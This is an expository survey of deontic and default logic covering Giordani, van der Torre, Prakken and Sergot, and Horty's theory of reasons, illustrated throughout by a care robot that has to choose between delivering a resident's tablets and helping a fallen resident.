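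Giordani separates three kinds of reason. Basic reasons are the starting point. Combined reasons come from putting compatible reasons together, and one may combine them further but not weaken them freely. Derivative reasons support whatever follows from a combined reason, and one may weaken them but not combine them. Giordani rejects the alternative of never weakening a reason that another reason opposes, because a person with reasons for two incompatible acts could then no longer infer a reason to do one or the other.

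Obligations require a further step, in which the agent selects the strong reasons from those available. An act is then obligatory if every selected reason can be narrowed down to a selected reason that guarantees the act. Giordani proves that obligations defined this way obey all the laws of SDL and two further axioms about obligations to have obligations. If he is right, SDL failed in the case of Ada and Ben because people used a logic of all-things-considered obligations to describe pro tanto ones.

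He illustrates the selection with Alice, who has promised to dine with Bob and with Carl but would rather not dine with both at once, because Bob dislikes Carl. If she has no preference between them, she ought to dine with at least one. If she prefers Bob, she ought to dine with Bob. She still has her reason to dine with Carl, but it is not selected.

The logic does not specify how the agent selects reasons. Giordani considers this more flexible but less transparent, because the selection leaves any ranking of the reasons implicit. For the care robot, this is mostly a disadvantage. A designer can enter "help" and "lock" as the selected reasons and obtain the right obligations, but the model will not show that "deliver" is missing because helping outranks it.

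### Is a second operator necessary?

A system whose only deontic operator is the all-things-considered O cannot express that a duty was defeated. Suppose two robots have both promised Ada her tablets and both see Ben fall. One has the norm "promised → deliver", and the other's designer left it out. With O alone, both robots reach the same conclusions: O(help), O(lock), O(¬deliver) and, when the tablets fail to arrive, O(tell). Any sentence built from O and the facts is true of both robots or of neither, so no such sentence can express that the first robot's duty was defeated and that the second never had it. With the pro tanto operator PT, the difference can be expressed, because PT(deliver) is true only of the first robot.

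A conditional operator makes the claim less secure. The first robot satisfies O(deliver | promised) and ¬O(deliver | promised ∧ fallen), and the second robot does not satisfy the first formula. But the same pattern appears if Ada releases the robot from its promise. The robot ought to deliver given the promise, but need not given the promise and the release, and in that case it lets nobody down. The conditionals show that a new fact made a difference, but not whether it outweighed the duty or ended it. PT can record which of these happened, as long as the designer treats a release as ending the promise and not as a stronger opposing duty.

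The norm base, however, already contains the information. The rule "promised → deliver" is still there, the promise is among the facts, and anyone can compare them with the conclusion O(¬deliver). An engineer who investigates Ada's complaint therefore doesn't need the second operator. One could define PT(*p*) to mean that some stored rule requires *p* and its condition holds, and PT would then add no information to a system that keeps its rules and facts. The original claim holds only for the language in which the system states its conclusions.

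The robot's own norms, however, can refer only to what their language can express. A designer may want "¬deliver → tell" to apply only when the robot had a duty to deliver. Without PT, the designer can write "promised ∧ ¬deliver → tell", but a prescription or a nurse's instruction might also create that duty, and each would need its own version of the norm. With PT, "PT(deliver) ∧ ¬deliver → tell" covers all of these sources and any the nursing home adds later.

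## Overridden duties and violated duties

The robot may break its promise to deliver Ada's tablets because it has gone to help Ben, or because it has stood idle in a corridor until noon. In the first case, a stronger duty overrode its duty to deliver, so it did nothing wrong. In the second, it did wrong by violating that duty. Several logicians have tried to treat violation as a kind of override, and the difficulties they met show why a logic has to distinguish the two.

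### Cancelling and overshadowing

Birds normally fly. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but has to withdraw that conclusion entirely on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A violated obligation, by contrast, remains in force. A borrower who keeps a library book too long has to pay a fine because the rule she broke still applies to her.

Van der Torre and Tan introduced the terms for this difference in *Cancelling and Overshadowing* (1995). The rule about penguins cancels the conclusion that Tweety flies, while the late return only overshadows the duty to return the book on time. An overshadowed obligation remains in force but is no longer to be acted on.

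In *Reasoning about Obligations* (1997), van der Torre reworks his papers with Tan and adds a distinction between strong and weak override. Suppose the rule about penguins is that they do not fly and that they live in the southern hemisphere, and suppose Tweety is a penguin in a northern zoo. Under strong override, being a penguin is enough to defeat the rule that birds fly. Under weak override, the penguin rule defeats the bird rule only while it applies itself. Tweety's address makes it inapplicable, so the conclusion that Tweety flies comes back. Strong override is the right model for exceptions, and weak override for conflicts that a priority settles. The full classification has three entries:

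| What defeats the obligation | Van der Torre's term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that violates it | factual defeasibility | overshadows |
| A more specific norm | strong overridden defeasibility | cancels |
| A stronger norm | weak overridden defeasibility | cancels and overshadows |

The last row looks contradictory, but it describes two different oughts. When a promise gives way to the prevention of a disaster, van der Torre holds that the promise is void as an actual obligation and only overshadowed as a prima facie one. For the robot, these are O(deliver) and PT(deliver). The three kinds of defeat then leave three different records:

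| Why Ada gets no tablets | O(deliver) | PT(deliver) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stands idle | in force, violated | in force, violated |
| The robot helps Ben | cancelled | in force, unfulfilled |
| Ada is fasting before an operation, and fasting residents get no tablets | cancelled | cancelled |

### Forrester's gentle murderer

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies if someone violates another obligation. Under Parent and van der Torre's formal test, one norm is contrary-to-duty relative to another if the first norm's condition is incompatible with what the second requires. The robot's norm "¬deliver → tell" meets this test relative to "promised → deliver".

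James Forrester's example from 1984 is more violent. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does kill him, he ought to kill him gently. Smith kills Jones. These statements seem consistent, yet standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them:

1. O(¬kill), given.
2. O(kill gently), from the conditional duty and the fact that Smith kills.
3. O(kill), from 2 by weakening, because killing gently entails killing.
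4. ¬O(kill), from 1 by axiom D.

Prakken and Sergot explain in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* why some familiar remedies fail. Assigning the two duties to different times does not work, because Smith violates the ban on killing at the same moment as he complies with the duty to be gentle. They would also keep some form of weakening, since anyone who ought not to kill must be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling.

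In the 1990s McCarty, and also Ryu and Lee, proposed handling such cases with nonmonotonic logic. The duty to kill gently has a narrower condition than the ban on killing and conflicts with it, so it looks like a specific rule that defeats a general one. Once Smith kills, O(¬kill) no longer follows, and the contradiction disappears.

If the duty to kill gently defeats the ban on killing whenever somebody kills, the ban applies only to people who are obeying it, and nobody can ever violate it. Under this reading, if Smith kills Jones gently, he complies with the one duty still in force and has done nothing wrong. Prakken and Sergot object that an obligation still applies in a situation where it is violated.

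They trace the problem to standard deontic logic, which divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones and cannot represent degrees in between. A ranking can represent these degrees by placing worlds without a killing first, worlds with a gentle killing second, and worlds with a brutal killing last. Let O(A | B) mean that A holds in the best worlds where B holds. Then O(¬kill | ⊤) and O(gently | kill) are both true. The condition "kill" marks what Prakken and Sergot call a context, something a person treats as settled when deciding what to do. Smith may treat the killing as settled and consider only how to do it, but the lawmaker does not have to treat it as settled and can still forbid it.

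### Chisholm's neighbours

Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example is harder because one of the conflicting duties is not stated. A man ought to go to help his neighbours, but he does not go. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he does not go.

1. O(go | ⊤), given.
2. O(tell | go), given.
3. O(¬tell | ¬go), given.
4. O(go ∧ tell | ⊤), from 1 and 2, because the man ought to go and, if he goes, to tell them.
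5. O(tell | ⊤), from 4 by weakening.
6. O(tell | ¬go), from 5 by adding a circumstance to the condition.

Lines 3 and 6 conflict. One can again treat the contrary-to-duty obligation as an override. O(¬tell | ¬go) is more specific than O(tell | ⊤), so it blocks the step from line 5 to line 6. This gives the right result, but van der Torre argues that it does so for the wrong reason, and he changes the example in two ways to show this.

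One change is to delete the norm that the man ought not to tell his neighbours if he does not go. Nothing then overrides line 5, so line 6 follows, and a man who is staying at home ought to tell his neighbours he is on his way, which is as absurd as before. The other change is to make the duty to go depend on an invitation. The man then has a derived duty to tell his neighbours if they invite him, and this extends to the case where they invite him and he does not go. The norm against telling them is still among the premises, but it cannot block the extension because "he does not go" is not a more specific condition than "they invite him".

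Staying at home defeats the man's duty to tell them, because he had that duty only on the assumption that he would go. Van der Torre writes this assumption into the derived obligation, so that the man ought to tell them *unless he does not go*. The premises need no such clause. Reasoning about facts works in the same way. Students are usually adults and adults usually have jobs, so one may guess that a given student has a job. A rule that students are usually unemployed would defeat this guess, and so would learning that the student is not an adult.

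Van der Torre counts this as defeat by a fact, which his table classes as overshadowing. That fits the duty to go, because the man has violated it and it remains in force. It is less convincing for the duty to tell, since telling the neighbours he is coming would now mislead them, and he seems not to owe them that message.

The care robot could have the same problem. Suppose the nursing home adds a sensible norm that a robot that delivers the tablets ought not to tell the resident they are not coming. Together with the duty to deliver, this norm implies a duty not to tell Ada. If the logic extends that duty to the case where the robot does not deliver the tablets, the duty contradicts "¬deliver → tell", and Ada may get neither the tablets nor the message.

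### The cottage fence

Prakken and Sergot's best-known example is a set of rules for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The rule about the sea is an exception to the ban, and the rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation. If two owners put up white fences, one by the sea and one inland, the owner by the sea violates nothing, because the ban does not apply to her. The inland owner complies with the rule about colour but violates the ban, and must pay any fine for that. Prakken and Sergot point out that a logic in which the rule about colour defeats the ban cannot express this difference, because it treats both owners alike and its conclusions omit the inland owner's violation.

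The objection leaves room for nonmonotonic logic. Prakken and Sergot sketch a nonmonotonic system themselves, on the condition that a contrary-to-duty obligation never defeats the duty whose violation it regulates. Not everyone has accepted the objection. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception, though they add a connective for reparation that links a duty to the remedy for breaking it.

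Van der Torre examines why a specificity test confuses the two owners. He replaces the sea with a dog, so the rule now requires a white fence if there is a dog. "If there is a fence" and "if there is a dog" are both narrower than no condition, and both rules contradict the ban, so a simple test classifies both as overrides. One can repair the test by also requiring that a rule's condition be compatible with fulfilling the duty it overrides. Having a dog is compatible with having no fence, but having a fence is not, so only the rule about dogs still overrides the ban.

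Van der Torre finds this repair ad hoc. He prefers to start from a general principle, that nobody can defeat an obligation merely by violating it:

From O(A | B), infer O(A | B ∧ ¬A).

Applying this to the ban gives O(¬fence | fence), which means that if there is a fence, it is a violation. The conclusion does not follow if there is also a dog, because the rule about dogs has defeated the ban. Many logics cannot state such a conclusion. Under the definition by best worlds, O(¬fence | fence) is always false, since every world with a fence has a fence. Parent and van der Torre call this the violation detection problem. A system can work around it by keeping O(¬fence | ⊤) and comparing it with the facts, provided it can also detect when an exception applies.

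To model the principle, van der Torre ranks worlds twice, by how normal they are and by how ideal they are. A dog makes a world less normal, while a fence without a dog makes it less ideal. If all we know is that there is a fence, we look at the most normal worlds with a fence. These contain no dog, so we presume a violation. He argues that an offender should have as little opportunity as possible to plead exceptional circumstances.

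Keeping violated duties in force also creates a problem. Suppose you ought to keep your promise and ought to apologise if you don't, and you don't keep it. Joining the two duties yields a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. Prakken and Sergot call this the pragmatic oddity. In the robot's case, it would be a duty to deliver Ada's tablets and tell her that they are not coming. Restricted joining avoids this if it joins only duties that can be fulfilled together given the condition. Here the condition is that the robot does not deliver, so the duty to deliver cannot be joined with the duty to tell.

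### Speeding safely

Van der Torre and Tan give a set of traffic rules that includes both an override and a contrary-to-duty obligation. Under these rules, you should not speed, but you should speed to prevent a possible disaster, and if you are speeding, you should speed safely. When the police stop a driver who is speeding safely, they have to decide whether she has violated the ban or falls under the exception.

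A driver who speeds when a disaster is threatening has not violated her duty proper. If no disaster is threatening, she has to pay the penalty however carefully she drove. The rule about disasters has to be stronger than the ban on speeding to defeat it. The rule about safe driving does not need to be stronger, because it only regulates how someone speeds and leaves the ban in force. A designer who ranks every contrary-to-duty norm above the duty it accompanies has therefore misunderstood the purpose of such norms.

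If the driver caused the emergency herself, van der Torre and Tan's logic records a violation even when she speeds to prevent a disaster, because agents should not escape their responsibilities by creating exceptional circumstances. This would matter for the robot if Ben had tripped over a trolley that it had left in the corridor.

### Exceptions and outweighing

Horty's standard example of an exception comes from table manners. You should not eat with your fingers, but if the dish is asparagus, you should. A guest who picks up a spear of asparagus has nothing to apologise for, since the rule about fingers was never meant for that dish. Someone who breaks a promise in order to rescue a stranger also acts rightly, but may owe the person they made the promise to an explanation or some compensation, because the promise still applied even though the rescue outweighed it.

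Van der Torre identifies patterns of inference that hold for outweighed duties and fail for exceptions. Under one of them, which he calls *forbidden conflict*, one ought not to bring about circumstances in which two duties would conflict. He imagines a woman who has promised to go to a birthday party and does not want to. She leaves her coffee machine on, and when the party begins she has to rush home to prevent a disaster. By then she ought to go home, but leaving the machine on was already a violation. There is no similar duty to avoid exceptions, so a rule against eating with one's fingers, with an exception for asparagus, gives nobody a reason not to order asparagus.

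Reinstatement is another such pattern. In an example from Parent and van der Torre, you see a child's unattended bike and ought not to take it. Then an elderly neighbour collapses, and you ought to take the bike and ride to the nearest phone. If you are not going to call for help, the ban on taking the bike applies again, so the emergency does not permit you to ride it round the block. A rule suspended by an exception need not apply again, as in the earlier case of the dog owner who cannot have a white fence.

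### Can a priority ordering tell them apart?

Written as ranked norms, the two kinds of case look the same:

(asparagus → fingers) > (⊤ → ¬fingers)

(fallen → help) > (promised → deliver)

The sign > shows which of two norms takes priority, but not what happens to the other. Parent and van der Torre note that one can represent an exception by giving the more specific norm a higher priority, and the update logic of van der Torre and Tan does this for prima facie duties. The resulting ranking doesn't show whether a norm took priority because it was an exception or because it mattered more.

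We cannot always recover the difference from the conditions of the norms. "Asparagus" is narrower than ⊤, while "fallen" is not narrower than "promised", which suggests that exceptions are the cases where the winning norm is more specific. But van der Torre formalises the promise as an unconditional duty to keep it and a conditional duty to prevent a disaster, which has the same form as the ban on fences and the rule about dogs. He accepts this and concludes that the operators must differ, with one for ordinary duties that have exceptions and another for prima facie duties. The choice of operator is then an input to the logic, like the ranking.

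The content of the norms is a better clue. Eating with one's fingers conflicts with the general rule in every case the asparagus norm covers, whereas helping Ben conflicts with delivering the tablets only because time is short. When circumstances alone produce the conflict, it is natural to suppose that both duties apply. But a conflict built into the norms does not always mean that only one duty applies. Taking the bike always conflicts with the ban on taking it, yet the child who comes back to find it gone may well deserve an explanation.

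A priority ordering alone therefore cannot separate exceptions from outweighing, so the designer must also record which is which. If Ada is fasting before an operation, the designer should mark the norm for withholding her tablets as an exception, so that PT(deliver) lapses along with O(deliver). The norm about falls should be marked as outweighing, so that PT(deliver) remains. The norm "PT(deliver) ∧ ¬deliver → tell" will then apply when the robot has gone to Ben but not when Ada is fasting. Without the marks, the robot would either apologise to Ada for withholding her tablets while she is fasting or fail to tell her about the delay while it helps Ben.

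## Horty's default logic of reasons

A designer who wants to mark one norm as an exception and another as merely stronger needs a logic that works on the norms themselves. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, does this by adding a set of default rules to ordinary logic. Each of Reiter's defaults has a premise A, a check C and a conclusion B. Someone who believes A, and whose beliefs are consistent with C, may conclude B. In the Tweety example, A is "Tweety is a bird", while C and B are both "Tweety flies". An extension is a set of beliefs that someone could reach by applying as many defaults as consistency allows and adding only what the defaults and logic support. Because defaults can conflict, the same facts may have several extensions.

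In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty uses default logic to explain how reasons support actions and beliefs. On his account, defaults provide the reasons. His defaults are simpler than Reiter's, with only a premise and a conclusion, but he adds a priority ordering. The same definitions cover beliefs about penguins and duties to residents.

### The definitions

A default theory with fixed priorities is a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩. W is a set of ordinary statements that serve as the facts, D is a set of defaults, and δ < δ′ means that the default δ′ is stronger than δ. The ordering may leave two defaults unranked. Prem(δ) is the premise of δ and Conc(δ) is its conclusion.

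A scenario S is any subset of D. It represents the defaults an agent might choose to rely on, and the theory must determine which choices are reasonable. Horty defines four statuses a default can have relative to a scenario.

| Status of δ in S | Condition |
|---|---|
| Triggered | W and the conclusions of S together entail Prem(δ) |
| Conflicted | W and the conclusions of S together entail ¬Conc(δ) |
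| Defeated | Some triggered default is stronger than δ, and its conclusion entails ¬Conc(δ) |
| Binding | δ is triggered, and is neither conflicted nor defeated |

A reason is the premise of a triggered default. The robot's promise is therefore a reason to deliver the tablets, and Ben's fall is a reason to help him.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Stability is not quite enough to make a scenario reasonable. Horty's counterexample has no facts and a single default, A → A. The scenario containing that default is stable because the default's conclusion supplies its own premise, but this is no basis for believing A. A proper scenario must therefore also be grounded, meaning that one can build it in steps from W, adding a default only when W and the conclusions already reached entail its premise.

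An extension is everything that follows logically from W and the conclusions of a proper scenario:

E = Th(W ∪ Conc(S))

Here Th stands for "all the logical consequences of", and Conc(S) for the conclusions of the defaults in S.

### The care robot, step by step

The facts are promised, fallen and ¬(help ∧ deliver). The defaults are the four norms in the robot's table, each named after its conclusion, so {help, lock} is the scenario containing "fallen → help" and "⊤ → lock".

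Helping Ben and delivering the tablets are logically consistent and conflict only because time is short. The definition of defeat therefore first needs a small adjustment so that it takes the facts in W into account. Without them, the delivery norm would count as undefeated, {deliver, lock} would be a second proper scenario, and the ranking would make no difference.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
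|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | help, deliver, lock | none | deliver | help, lock |
| {help, lock} | all four | deliver | deliver | help, lock, tell |
| {help, lock, tell} | all four | deliver | deliver | help, lock, tell |
| {deliver, lock} | help, deliver, lock | help | deliver | lock |

The empty scenario is unstable because two defaults are binding in it and it contains neither. Adding them gives {help, lock}, which makes a third default binding. Adding that one gives {help, lock, tell}, where the process stops. In the last row, the robot goes to Ada instead. This scenario is unstable because Ben's fall still triggers the stronger norm, which defeats the delivery norm even though the robot is not relying on the stronger norm. The other twelve possible scenarios are also unstable.

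The single extension contains help, lock, tell and ¬deliver, so the robot ought to help Ben, lock the cabinet and tell Ada. Help and the shortage of time together imply ¬deliver, which triggers "¬deliver → tell" even though nobody has entered ¬deliver as a fact. The robot can therefore tell Ada about the delay as soon as Ben falls, without waiting for noon to pass.

The drawback of this early warning is that triggering treats what the robot ought to do as if the robot were going to do it, and the theory cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the robot stands idle and someone reviews the afternoon later. ¬help and ¬deliver are then both facts, and they conflict with the two main norms in every scenario, so only lock and tell remain. Worse, every extension includes all the facts, so "the robot does not help Ben" appears among the things that ought to be so. A designer can avoid this while the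 robot is deliberating by leaving out of W anything that is still up to the robot. That does not help the reviewer, who wants to know which duties the robot violated.

### Oughts when nothing settles the conflict

If there is only one extension, the robot ought to do whatever it contains, but if there are several, we have to choose what counts as a conclusion. Horty illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. By default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, and neither default is stronger, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other.

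One could pick a single extension. Horty finds this sensible, but it is hard to turn into a logic because the conclusions depend on which one is picked. One could instead accept every conclusion that appears in at least one extension. Horty calls this "crazy" for beliefs, since it means believing both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not. The cautious policy is to accept only the conclusions that appear in every extension, which leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist.

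The second policy is much less crazy for oughts, because people do seem to have duties that they cannot jointly fulfil. Horty's theory therefore allows two accounts of obligation:

- **Conflict account:** O(*p*) holds if some extension contains *p*.
- **Disjunctive account:** O(*p*) holds if every extension contains *p*.

They agree about the original care robot example, which has only one extension. They differ if we remove the priority between helping and delivering. The delivery norm is then no longer defeated, and there are two proper scenarios, {help, lock, tell} and {deliver, lock}.

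| Statement | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|
| O(help) | true | false |
| O(deliver) | true | false |
| O(help ∨ deliver) | true | true |
| O(help ∧ deliver) | false | false |
| O(lock) | true | true |
| O(tell) | true | false |
| O(deliver ∨ tell) | true | true |

The conflict account keeps both duties without the explosion that such conflicts cause in standard deontic logic, because it never combines statements from different extensions. Each extension is consistent, so joining and weakening statements within it cannot cause explosion.

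The conflict account makes O(tell) true alongside O(deliver), so a program that treated its obligations as a list of tasks might bring Ada her tablets and also tell her that they are not coming. The robot has to track which duties belong together. The disjunctive account implies only that the robot must deliver or tell, until it makes its choice. One can work out what it ought to do given its choice by adding that choice to W. If help is added, there is only one extension, and it contains tell.

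Van Fraassen's proposal about imperatives is a special case of the conflict account. If every default has the premise ⊤ and none has priority over another, the proper scenarios are the maximal sets of imperatives the agent can carry out together. Horty's theory adds conditions, which allow one duty to trigger another, and priorities, which the robot needs to put Ben first.

The conflict account is not a logic of pro tanto obligation, however. It yields O(deliver) when the two norms are unranked, but not when helping ranks higher, because then no extension contains deliver. In the ranked case, the duty to Ada shows up in the scenario instead of the extension. The delivery norm is still triggered in the scenario, so the promise is still a reason by Horty's definition, whatever force a defeated reason may have.

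For an agent that must act, the disjunctive account is closer to an all-things-considered ought. It never requires two incompatible acts, and it leaves the robot free to choose between Ada and Ben when their claims are equal. But the duty to help or deliver is what logicians call a floating conclusion. Every extension contains it, but different defaults support it in different extensions. Horty doubts that we should always accept floating conclusions. He imagines that his parents have half a million dollars each and that he wants to put a deposit on a yacht, but would lose the deposit if he could not pay the balance. His brother says that their father's money will go to the brother and their mother's to Horty. His sister says that their mother's money will go to the sister and their father's to Horty. Both siblings are usually reliable. In each extension Horty inherits half a million dollars,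 yet paying the deposit looks rash, because both siblings may be wrong.

Other floating conclusions seem acceptable. A man born in Holland with a Norwegian name is presumably Dutch or Norwegian, and either way one may guess that he skates. Horty leaves open how to tell the good cases from the bad ones. For duties, the distinction between constitutive and epistemic conditionals offers some help. If the robot really made a promise and Ben fell, both reasons certainly exist, so the duty to act on at least one is secure. But if the reasons are two call lights on a faulty panel, the duty to answer one of them is about as doubtful as the conclusion about the yacht.

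### Priorities as conclusions

So far the ranking of defaults has been a fixed input. People also reason about which consideration matters more, and Horty extends the theory to cover this. He names each default and adds statements such as "deliver < help" to the language. These statements can appear in W or as the conclusion of a default. W also contains axioms that make the ordering transitive and prevent two defaults from each outranking the other.

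Each scenario then has a ranking of its own:

δ <ₛ δ′ if and only if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ δ < δ′

The sign ⊢ means "entails". A scenario is proper if it meets the earlier definition with <ₛ as the ranking, so the defaults one relies on must still qualify under the ranking they imply.

For example, the nursing home might have a general policy that falls come before deliveries, written as the default ⊤ → (deliver < help). A doctor's rule might reverse the order when a resident's tablets are urgent, written as urgent → (help < deliver). A further default ranks the doctor's rule above the policy. If Ada's tablets are not urgent, only the policy applies and the robot goes to Ben. If they are urgent, the doctor's rule defeats the policy, so delivering outranks helping and the robot goes to Ada. Without the further default, there would be two proper scenarios, one for each ranking.

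This comes closer to Ross's view that the order of two duties varies with the case, though someone still has to supply the defaults about urgency. A nurse can then inspect those defaults as rules, and a ranking that an agent had learned could be added to the theory as a rule too.

### Excluding a default

A reason can also be excluded from a decision without being outweighed. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but sending his son there would undermine support for public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise requires him to leave the harm to public education out of his deliberation, but it doesn't reduce that harm and isn't itself a reason for or against the school.

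Horty represents this with a predicate, Out(δ), meaning that the default δ is excluded. He redefines triggering so that δ is triggered in S only if W and the conclusions of S entail its premise and do not entail Out(δ). An excluded default is never triggered, so it provides no reason and cannot defeat anything. In Colin's case, a default excludes every consideration that does not concern his son's welfare. The default about public education is therefore excluded, and Colin ought to choose the private school.

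Exclusion gives the care robot's designer the missing way to mark exceptions. If Ada is fasting before an operation, the default "fasting → Out(deliver)" removes the promise from the robot's reasons. When Ben falls, the delivery norm is still triggered, but the stronger norm defeats it. Neither case yields O(deliver), but the scenarios record different explanations. Exclusion only removes a reason for an act, without giving the robot a reason against it, so the home also needs a norm requiring the robot to withhold the tablets from fasting residents. Because ¬deliver would then trigger the norm about telling Ada, the home should exclude that norm too.

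The same device can restore a defeated duty. If a nurse reaches Ben first, he has still fallen, so "fallen" stays in W and would otherwise keep triggering the help norm. With the default "attended → Out(help)", the norm is no longer triggered and cannot defeat anything. The proper scenario is then {deliver, lock} together with the excluding default, and the robot ought to go to Ada.

Horty names Stephen Perry, Jonathan Dancy and Mark Schroeder as philosophers who have treated exclusion as an extreme loss of strength. He once developed such a theory himself, in which a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. He now objects that excluding a default this way also excludes every weaker one. If a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major, the soldier should obey the captain. But the captain ranks below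 the major, so a threshold that excluded the major's order would exclude the captain's too. Similarly, the care robot's default to lock the cabinet ranks below its default to deliver the tablets, so if Ada's fast excluded the delivery under a threshold, the robot would also leave the cabinet open.

Sometimes the weaker defaults should be excluded too. If one mathematician claims to have proved a result, a more reliable one claims to have refuted it, and a third, more reliable still, says that the second cannot be trusted, then the first should not be trusted either. Horty handles such cases by adding a rule to W that when a default is excluded, all weaker defaults are excluded as well. The theory works with or without this rule, so the designer has to decide whether it applies.

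Horty's definitions allow a weak default to exclude a strong one, so a low-ranking norm such as "in quiet hours, disregard falls" would exclude the norm about Ben. The epistemologist John Pollock thought that a weaker consideration could never undercut a stronger one. Horty disagrees, citing the different standards of evidence in law, but he accepts that a weaker military order should not exclude a stronger one. He tentatively suggests writing into the stronger default's conclusion that the default is not excluded. The proper scenario, he says, then contains only the stronger default.

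Horty's definitions also allow a second stable scenario. If the robot relies on the quiet-hours norm, the help norm is excluded and therefore not triggered, and an untriggered default cannot defeat the norm that excluded it. Putting ¬Out(help) among the facts gives firmer protection, because the quiet-hours norm then conflicts with W in every scenario. Nothing could then exclude the help norm, so the designer would have to deal with the nurse's arrival by narrowing that norm's condition.

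### Trouble with the definition of defeat

The definition of defeat compares defaults one pair at a time, and this causes errors when three norms interact. A robot might have two important errands and a trivial one, with time for any two of them. It ought to run the important ones. But neither important errand alone rules out the trivial one, so neither defeats it. The scenario containing one important errand and the trivial one is therefore proper, and the priority of the important errands has no effect.

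Nair acknowledged the opposite error in his simple model, where a defeated default goes on defeating others. When there is a fire near Ada's room, Ben's fall still triggers the help norm, so the duty to deliver counts as defeated even though the robot is evacuating Ada's corridor instead of helping Ben. Ada does not get a message either, because nothing in the scenario entails ¬deliver.

One repair fixes both errors. It lets a triggered default δ′ defeat a weaker default δ in S only if adding δ′ to S, and removing only defaults weaker than δ′, can produce a consistent set that rules out δ. In the errands case, the robot can swap the trivial errand for the missing important one, so the trivial errand is now defeated. In the fire, adding the help norm would require removing the stronger evacuation norm. The help norm therefore defeats nothing, and the robot ought to evacuate Ada and give her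 the tablets.

Some theories have no proper scenario. Horty's example has a default for A and a stronger default from A to ¬A. A nursing home might accidentally write such a pair, with one norm to keep the night light on and a stronger one to switch it off whenever it is on. Relying on the first norm triggers the second, which defeats the first. Without the first, nothing triggers the second, so the first becomes binding again. Horty mentions three responses: forbidding such cycles in the notation, generalising the definition of a proper scenario with methods from theories of truth, or accepting that some theories have no proper scenario.

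A robot would be unwise to rely on a theory that may have no extensions. One muddle about a night light leaves the whole theory, including the part about Ben, without any. The conflict account then makes nothing obligatory, while the disjunctive account makes every statement obligatory, because no extension lacks it. A designer who uses either account needs to check that a proper scenario exists before deriving any duties.

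Ranked chains of norms cause further disagreement. In the order puzzle, for instance, a weak norm triggers a strong one that contradicts a norm of middle rank. According to the mathematical review of Horty's paper *Defaults with priorities* (2007), the literature already contained a number of proposals for using a ranking in default logic.

### Prakken's criticism

All of Horty's defaults have plain statements as conclusions. A norm about promises is written "promised → deliver", and the word "ought" appears only when someone reads the extension. One can instead write the obligation into the norm, as promised → O(deliver). Prakken (1996), in *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning*, recommends this second approach. He argues that a special nonmonotonic logic for deontic statements has limitations, and that combining an existing nonmonotonic logic with a deontic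 logic is better. A project summary, *Deontic reasoning*, identifies Horty's work as Prakken's case study and calls the limitations inherent. Prakken adds modal expressions such as O to the language of Reiter's default logic, and uses an argumentation framework built on it to analyse moral dilemmas and prima facie obligations.

The care robot example shows how the extra operator is useful. Suppose the robot's norm base also contains a prediction that residents who are asleep at noon do not get their tablets. In Horty's notation this is asleep → ¬deliver, which has the same form as a norm. If the prediction is very reliable and the designer ranks it highly, it defeats the duty to deliver, so expecting the robot to fail excuses the failure. If the norm instead concludes O(deliver), the two no longer conflict, because it is consistent to say that the tablets will not arrive but ought to. The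 operator would also help the reviewer who finds the robot idle, since the same extension can contain both O(help) and ¬help, which together record a violation.

Part of the criticism does not apply to Horty's later theory of reasons. Prakken cites papers that Horty published between 1991 and 1994, before that theory. The later theory is already a general default logic, which treats Tweety, Nixon and the robot alike and introduces oughts only at the end. One could also add O to its background language without changing the definitions of triggering or defeat.

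Horty's approach has the advantage of deriving the laws of obligation from the way reasons combine. On the disjunctive account, joining is valid because if two statements are each in every extension, so is their conjunction. On the conflict account, joining fails because the two statements may be in different extensions. If the defaults use SDL as their deontic logic, joining is assumed from the start, and the conflicting obligations O(deliver) and O(help) contradict each other, so the default logic has to keep them out of the same extension.

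The later theory still mixes predictions with duties when D contains both, and it drops obligations once they are violated. A designer who needs only a decision between Ada and Ben can do without the operator O, but a designer whose robot must also predict what will happen, or account afterwards for what it failed to do, has good reason to follow Prakken and write O into the norms.

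## Whether a defeated reason keeps any force

After Ben falls, the promise still triggers the delivery default, so by Horty's definition it is still a reason to deliver Ada's tablets. Horty reserves "good reason" for a reason that is neither conflicted nor defeated, so the promise does not qualify as one.

In his review, Thomason describes reasons more narrowly, as the premises of "used" defaults, meaning those that are binding in the agent's scenario. On this reading, the promise stops being a reason as soon as Ben falls. Both readings always give the same result about what the robot ought to do, but Ada's claim survives only on the wider one. Horty's own wording favours the wider reading, which also fits the rest of his theory better, since "defeated reason" would be a contradiction on the narrower one.

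### Defeated, excluded and never triggered

Suppose Ben has fallen and the robot goes to help him, in four versions of the story.

| Version | What differs | Delivery default | Is there a reason to deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated | nothing: the robot promised, and the default is on file | triggered, defeated | yes |
| Excluded | Ada released the robot from its promise, and "released → Out(deliver)" is on file | not triggered | no |
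| Never triggered | the robot promised nothing | not triggered | no |
| Missing | the robot promised, but the designer left the default out | none | no |

These versions all have the same list of duties, as did the earlier pair of robots, one of which lacked the delivery norm. The full extension also contains other statements. In the excluded version it includes Out(deliver), and in the never-triggered version it lacks the statement that the robot promised. But the extension is the same in the defeated and missing versions, so it doesn't show whether the robot had a reason to deliver.

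The scenario, as a list of defaults, does not help either. It is {help, lock, tell} in every version except the one with exclusion, where it also contains the excluding default. A defeated default belongs to no proper scenario, so a log of the rules the robot relied on is not enough to find it. One has to check the stored defaults against the facts and the scenario's conclusions.

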